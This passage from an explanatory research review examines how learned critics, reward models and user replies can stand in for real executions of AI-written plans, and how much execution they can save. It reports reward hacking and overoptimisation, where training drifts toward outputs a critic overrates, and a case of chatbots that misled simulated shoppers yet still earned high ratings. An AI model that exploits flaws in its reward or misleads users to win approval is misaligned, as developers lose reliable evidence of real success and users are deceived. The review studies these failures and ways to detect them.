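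Liu, Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. An error that is the same for all eight plans cancels out in a comparison. A search can change the plan in any direction, so it tends to move towards plans where the critic's error is more favourable. A critic's accuracy therefore depends on the source of the plans as well as on the critic itself.

Their own planner has the network propose plans and uses the world model only to choose among them. Averaged over three world models, it solved 78.7% of maze tasks, while the long search solved 67.6% and used about 80 times as much computation. Making five small adjustments to each proposal, with a penalty for moving far from the original, raised the planner's success rate to 89.1%. These results come from searching with a fixed critic rather than training a model on its scores, but both select for whatever the critic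 overrates.

### Replacing software tests with a critic

In software, researchers can directly compare a learned critic with execution feedback. The reward for an AI agent that repairs a program usually comes from tests that run the repaired program and check its behaviour. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a critic that reads the record of the agent's work and the proposed repair, then estimates the probability that the repair succeeds. The critic does not run any code, but it learned from about 100,000 attempts that the researchers had labelled by running tests.

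When the critic chose among 32 attempts per problem, the success rate of the model Qwen3-Coder-Max rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. Critics trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could make results worse as the number of candidates grew, because a critic that badly overrates a single repair can choose it over better ones.

A critic that was good at choosing the best attempt wasn't necessarily fit for training. Two early versions improved the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points when they chose among attempts, but training progressed steadily on the first one's scores and collapsed on the second's. An invented example with four attempts at one problem shows how this can happen. The "push" is an attempt's score minus the group's average, and it determines whether training makes that attempt more or less likely.

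| Attempt | Really works | Critic A's score | Push from A | Critic B's score | Push from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.90 | +0.35 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.20 | −0.35 |
| 3 | no | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 4 | no | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

Both critics choose attempt 1, so they look equally good as selectors. But training uses all four scores, and critic B's scores discourage a working repair and slightly encourage a broken one.

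Shum and colleagues therefore add two measures. The first is AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Critic A has an AUC of 100% and critic B has 50%. The second is calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the success rates of attempts with similar scores. The critic that trained well had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other critic's, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

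It is uncertain how much calibration itself contributed, because the two critics differed in both calibration and AUC. A calibrated critic does not always move the model, on average, in the same direction as true outcomes would, although Shum and colleagues argue that it does. For example, a critic that gives a score of 0.5 to every attempt at a problem with a 50% success rate is perfectly calibrated, but the model learns nothing from those scores. AUC is also flawed as a measure here, because the researchers calculated it over attempts at all 500 test problems together, so a critic can raise its AUC just by recognising easy problems.

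They then trained a model with each kind of reward. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, the 500 real software problems. The other columns show results on other tests of software skills.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and critic | 54.8% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 51.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
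| Critic only | – | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated critic | – | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On the main benchmark, the critic alone brought faster progress than the tests alone at first, but weaker results later in training. On the four additional benchmarks, the two did equally well. Combining them solved only 15 more problems out of 500 on the main benchmark, but it also did better on the other four.

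The tests also have faults, which helps explain why they didn't win easily. Some check details that the problem description never mentions, and others have nothing to do with the problem. Programs generated many of the tests, and nobody checked them. A test also gives only a pass or a fail, so it can't distinguish a nearly correct repair from any other failed one.

The combined reward is 1 plus the critic's score if the repair passes the tests, and the critic's score alone if the agent finishes but the repair fails them. Since the score is between 0 and 1, a failed repair never receives a higher reward than a successful one. The critic's score only affects the ranking within each group, so the tests limit the damage from overrated repairs. A developer without test results would not have this protection.

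### Scoring single steps

A critic can also score each step, which would show a model where a long plan went wrong. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested such a critic on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. At randomly chosen moments, they had the agent try alternative actions and estimated each action's chance of success by continuing from it three times. The critic ordered 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly. Its accuracy was 53% in the half of the pairs where its scores for the two actions were closest, and 71% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. When one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, the critic ordered 11 of the 12 pairs correctly.

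Three continuations are a noisy measure, so 57% probably understates the critic's accuracy. Even so, the critic raised the agent's success rate. At every step, the agent proposed four actions and the critic picked the one it judged would lead to the best next state. The agent succeeded 70.4% of the time this way, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common proposal. Most of the critic's mistakes evidently concerned choices that made little difference.

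Gao, Zhang and colleagues use the critic in training only as far as real outcomes support it. In each round, the agent repeats part of some tasks with a different action, which shows whether the action the critic preferred really did better. They sort these comparisons into three groups by the size of the critic's value gap. If the preferred action raised the success rate by $g$ on average over $n$ comparisons, the group's weight is

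$$w = \frac{n}{n+40}\times\frac{g}{0.05},$$

limited to between 0 and 1, and set to 0 if there are fewer than 20 comparisons. A gain of 2 percentage points over 100 comparisons gives a weight of 0.29. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of tasks, the full method reached 52.9% success, compared with 39.3% for ordinary PPO with slightly fewer real steps. A simpler version reached 47.2%, and the same version without the critic's comparisons reached 40.8%, so the extra attempts alone don't account for the gain.

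Critics have most trouble with early steps. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary critic ranked actions little better than chance when the outcome was still far away. The researchers trained a critic to predict eventual success directly and weighted its influence by two measures of reliability. One compares the critic's Brier score with the score from always predicting the base rate, and the other is the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions explain.

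Weighting the success-based credit improved scores more than adding the credit did. On BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, the agent scored 46.25% without the credit, 48.00% with it and 51.75% when it was also weighted. On AppWorld, the scores were 43.97%, 45.83% and 49.12%. Both reliability measures pool different tasks, so they share AUC's weakness. Gao, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing actions taken from the same situation.

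### Remedies and how well they work

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the model can move from its original version. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't raise the true reward achieved at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Short searches helped more clearly in the maze. With one world model, success rose from 84.0% with no adjustments to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. Developers can find the right limit only by checking some real outcomes.

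Correcting a known bias is less reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a penalty for long answers changed the results but didn't prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

An ensemble averages the scores of several critics or takes the lowest. In the invented example with 100 plans per request, averaging four critics with independent errors would raise the chosen plan's true value from 1.77 to 2.24. If the critics shared half of their error variance, it would rise only to 1.97. Averaging would not reduce a flaw common to all four, and critics trained on the same data tend to share flaws. Aouad and colleagues cite two earlier studies of ensembles. In the title of one, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

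Retraining the critic on the model's latest work addresses the cause more directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated that dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the true reward, so each further round would add less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, presents these diminishing gains as a finding, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton hadn't tested their calculation.

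Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested a critic that judges actions by the consequences a world model predicts, and compared a world model updated in every round with one that stayed fixed. Late in training on ScienceWorld, when the critic's values for the actions were far apart and the actions led to different outcomes, its preferred action was the better one in 88% to 93% of cases with the updated world model and in 53% to 64% with the fixed one. The agent's final success rate was 47.2% with updates and 38.7% without, though the second figure comes from a single run. The fixed model had mainly become outdated, because the agent reached situations the model hadn't learned about. A critic can therefore lose accuracy even if nothing is exploiting its errors.

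Updating the critic took little extra work in that experiment because the agent was carrying out its actions anyway, and every action supplied new training data. When a language model writes plans for people, there is no such data unless someone follows the plans.

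## How many executions a critic can save

Developers can combine a critic with real executions, for example by having the critic score thousands of plans, paying people to follow a small random sample, and using the results to correct the critic. How many executions this saves depends on the critic's accuracy and, even more, on what the developers use the forecasts for.

### Correcting many forecasts with a few executions

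Suppose a developer wants to know how often people succeed with a new model's plans. A critic scores 10,000 plans and forecasts an average success rate of 80%. The developer picks 100 of the plans at random and has one person follow each. The critic's average forecast for these 100 plans was 78%, but only 62 people succeed. The forecast was 16 percentage points too high for the sample, so the developer subtracts 16 points from the original 80% and estimates a 64% success rate for all 10,000 plans.

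This is slightly above the 62% observed because the sampled plans had slightly lower forecasts than the rest. The forecasts give an average over many plans, and the executions correct its bias.

People who run simulations have long used this method under the name "control variates". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version for machine-learning forecasts. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the forecasts, and better forecasts make the intervals narrower. *PPI++* (2023) added a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the forecasts count:

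$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_n).$$

Here $\bar{Y}_n$ is the success rate among the $n$ executed plans, $\bar{f}_n$ is the average forecast for those plans, and $\bar{f}_{\text{all}}$ is the average forecast for all plans. In the example, a weight of 1 gives 64%, and a weight of 0, which ignores the critic, gives 62%.

### The saving is the squared correlation

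If forecasts are free, the developer can collect so many that $\bar{f}_{\text{all}}$ has practically no random error. All the remaining error comes from the $n$ executed plans. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the outcomes and the forecasts, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right).$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = \text{Cov}(Y,f)/\sigma_f^2$. Substituting that value, and writing $r$ for the correlation between forecast and outcome, gives

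$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-r^2)}{n}.$$

Without a critic, $n_0$ executions would give a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n_0$. The two are equal when

$$n = (1-r^2)\,n_0,$$

so the critic saves a fraction $r^2$ of the executions. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of machine-learning experiments had an $r^2$ of 0.49, which would save about half. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, also give the result for a limited supply of forecasts. If the critic scores $N$ plans besides the $n$ executed ones, the reduction in variance shrinks from $r^2$ to $r^2N/(N+n)$. Ten extra forecasts per execution therefore keep 91% of the benefit, and one keeps half.

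The saving is much smaller for critics that are only slightly better than guessing. Suppose the developer wants to know how often a new model's plan works better than an old model's plan for the same question. If each model has the better plan about half the time, and the critic picks the better plan with probability $q$ whichever model wrote it, then $r = 2q - 1$.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation $r$ | Executions saved |
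|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% |

The best forecaster in Balepur and colleagues' Planorama study had a pairwise accuracy of 60%. The study cost about $4,000, so a saving of 4% would be worth $160. Getting most of that saving would take about ten forecasts per attempt, or over 40,000 in total, which would cost more than $400 even at one cent each.

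Because the correlation is squared, a critic with 40% accuracy also saves as many executions as one with 60%. For the less accurate critic, the best weight $\lambda$ is negative, so the method uses its forecasts in reverse.

### Why measured savings are modest

A critic can't predict the luck in a single person's attempt. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), an early application of control variates to language models' output, showed that the saving depends on this noise as well as on the quality of the critic. Suppose plans have an average success rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between plans, and one person tries each plan. A critic that knew every plan's true success rate would have an $r^2$ of only

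$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.09$$

with the outcomes. Even this perfect critic would save just 9% of the attempts.

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured savings for human preferences, which are easier to collect than the results of plans. They estimated how often people prefer one language model's answers to another's. Existing critics reduced the number of human judgements needed by up to 12.2%, and critics fine-tuned on earlier judgements reduced it by up to 24.8%. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50. A developer can estimate the saving in advance from a small number of human judgements.

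Developers of the strongest models face another limit, because they have no better model to use as a critic. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) showed that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

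But skipping the correction is risky. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared translation systems on six datasets. The 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from a language model critic were very narrow, but they contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

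They also showed that when both systems answer the same questions, the correlation that matters is between the *difference* in the critic's scores and the difference in the human scores. A critic that only recognises hard questions gives both answers the same score, so it saves nothing.

### Estimating an average and training a model

All these savings apply to estimating averages, such as a model's success rate, whereas training needs a score for each plan. Subtracting 16 points from every score, as in the invented example, corrects the average but would not affect training with GRPO, which uses only the differences between scores.

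Developers can instead correct the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a method in which the developer calculates the loss on many examples using a model's labels, then adjusts it by the average difference between the losses with real labels and with the model's labels on a small set that has both. This helps only if the two losses are sufficiently correlated across examples.

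*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) tested a correction for preference training that mixes human labels with biased AI labels. The correction substantially narrowed the gap to a model trained entirely on true labels. But a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the "human" labels and also judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction works with labels from people.

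Training also changes the plans, and the critic's errors change with them. A correction based on earlier plans may be wrong for later ones, so the developer needs new executions in every round. Rare flaws are especially hard to correct. If the critic badly overrates one plan in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing such a plan. But if training rewards such plans until they make up 5% of the total, the chance rises above 99%. A developer who regularly executes small random samples can therefore see when to stop training, even if the samples are too small to supply the reward.

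### Filtering candidates before execution

A weak critic can save far more executions when it only decides which candidates to try. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (January 2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tested this with programs that AI agents had written for data-science competitions. They formed 18,438 pairs from 895 programs for 26 tasks and asked language models which program in each pair would score higher. The models had the code and a written report on the data, but couldn't run anything.

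DeepSeek-V3.2 was right about 61.5% of the pairs and GPT-5.1 about 58.8%. Always picking the more complex program gave 50.8%. In a separate analysis of which inputs the models need, accuracy rose from 56.7% with the code alone to 61.3% with the data report. In one case, the report showed that the dataset had only about 5,500 examples, so the model chose a simple method over a large neural network that would probably have overfitted.

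By the formula for pairs, an accuracy of 61.5% would save about 5% of the executions needed to estimate an average. But Zheng and colleagues built an agent, ForeAgent, that uses the forecasts to filter candidates. It proposes ten changes to a program, compares them in pairs, runs only the most promising one, and uses the result to choose its next step. They report that it converged six times as fast as AIDE, the agent they adapted to build it, which runs every candidate.

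A calculation shows how such a weak forecaster can help so much. If forecasts and results have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation $\rho$, pairwise accuracy is

$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

so an accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.35. Suppose the agent is looking for a change that ranks in the top 5% of everything it might propose. If it runs changes at random, it needs 20 runs on average. If it runs the one with the best forecast out of every ten, each run has about a 12.5% chance, and it needs eight. For a change in the top 1%, the average falls from 100 runs to about 32.

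The filter is useful because proposals are easy to generate and most of its mistakes do little harm. The agent wastes only one run finding out that an accepted candidate is bad, and it can usually find another good candidate if the filter rejects one.

The evidence for ForeAgent is thinner than its headline result suggests. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five tasks, three times each. On average it beat 73.9% of the human competitors, compared with 69.5% for AIDE. About four fifths of this gain came from one task, identifying cacti in aerial photographs, and ForeAgent did slightly worse than AIDE on another. When it ran two candidates per round instead of one, it beat only 64.2% of the competitors, although with so few runs this could be chance.

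Running programs is also an imperfect way to compare them. The agent tests each program on part of the available data, and the program that did better on this test had the better final score only 72.2% of the time. The problem is worse when people carry out the plans, because a handful of attempts per plan often can't show which of two plans is better. With a filter, people have fewer plans to try, but they still need as many attempts to judge each one.

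The same arrangement could be used in alignment training. A critic would discard most of a model's plans, people would carry out the rest, and the results would determine the reward. The critic could no longer give a bad plan a high reward, but it could keep a good kind of plan from being tried, so developers would also need to execute some of the plans it rejects.

### Which plans to execute

Which plans to execute depends on what the developer wants to learn. To estimate the average success rate, the developer can safely use a random sample, but testing more of the plans the critic is unsure about can save more executions. Suppose a well-calibrated critic gives half the plans a 95% chance of success and the other half a 50% chance. Results vary much more in the second half, so it should get about 70% of the executions, with the results then weighted so that each half counts equally. This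 takes about 13% fewer executions than an even split for the same precision.

The calculation depends on the critic's confidence being justified. Overoptimisation produces plans that the critic is confidently wrong about, so a developer who tested only the plans the critic was unsure about would miss them. Executing the highest-scoring plans is a better way to detect overoptimisation, because their scores tend to contain the most error.

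To compare two models, people should test both on the same questions. In Gao, Sicilia and Shi's translation data, using different inputs for each system increased the variance of the corrected estimates by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. For plans, this means having different people carry out the two models' plans for each question, as Planorama did.

### Learning from what users write next

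People try out language models' answers every day, and some report what happened. For example, a user may run a program and paste in the error message. Developers can collect these replies without paying study participants.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on these replies. A language model sorted each user's next message in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, into five levels of satisfaction: explicit rejection, correction of an error, an unclear reaction, positive engagement such as a related follow-up question, and explicit satisfaction. Removing the unclear cases left about 186,000 examples.

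In a sample of 10,000 user replies, 82% expressed no opinion of the chatbot's previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Users also complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints. Without this correction, their smaller model's accuracy on test questions where refusing was correct fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

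The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, did better than much bigger reward models on some tests and worse on others. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a more attractively written wrong one, it scored 69.7%, and the best conventional model scored 62.8%. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best. Training Llama-3.1-8B on WildReward's scores raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while training it on the scores of ArmoRM, one of the reward models that did poorly in Planorama, raised it to 60.4.

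WildReward's scores also indicate which cases to send to people. On one benchmark, it was right on about 87% of pairs in the half where its two scores differed most. Its overall accuracy implies that it was right on about 70% of pairs in the other half, where human judgements would help most.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the replies without a reward model. They show the language model the user's next message and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each piece of its original answer. For the piece $y_i$, the training signal is

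$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the piece, $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. The objection makes the words after "yes" less likely, so training discourages them. If a word's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, for instance, its signal is about −1.8. When the next message is about something else, the signal is close to zero.

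Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following exact instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. When they trained it on randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were about half as large, and its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

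Neither study measured whether people succeeded with a plan, and a satisfied reply is weak evidence that they did. Many users thank a chatbot before trying its advice. WildReward counts a related follow-up question as a good sign, though the user may be asking because the plan is confusing. Silence is also ambiguous, because people stop writing whether they succeed or give up. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers gave high ratings to chatbots that had misled them about what they were buying. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users may reward misleading answers.

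A message that reports a result, such as an error or a failed recipe, is much closer to execution feedback than thanks are, and developers could separate the two. They would still hear mostly from people whose plans failed in an obvious way, so they would need to ask a random sample of the users who didn't report a result what happened.

This data is cheap, whereas 186,000 attempts at Planorama's rate of about 91 cents each would cost around $170,000. But the $1-r^2$ rule limits how many attempts satisfaction can save, as it does for any other forecast. If satisfaction had a correlation of 0.3 with success, even unlimited free satisfaction labels would save only 9% of the attempts needed to estimate a success rate, or about $360 of Planorama's $4,000.
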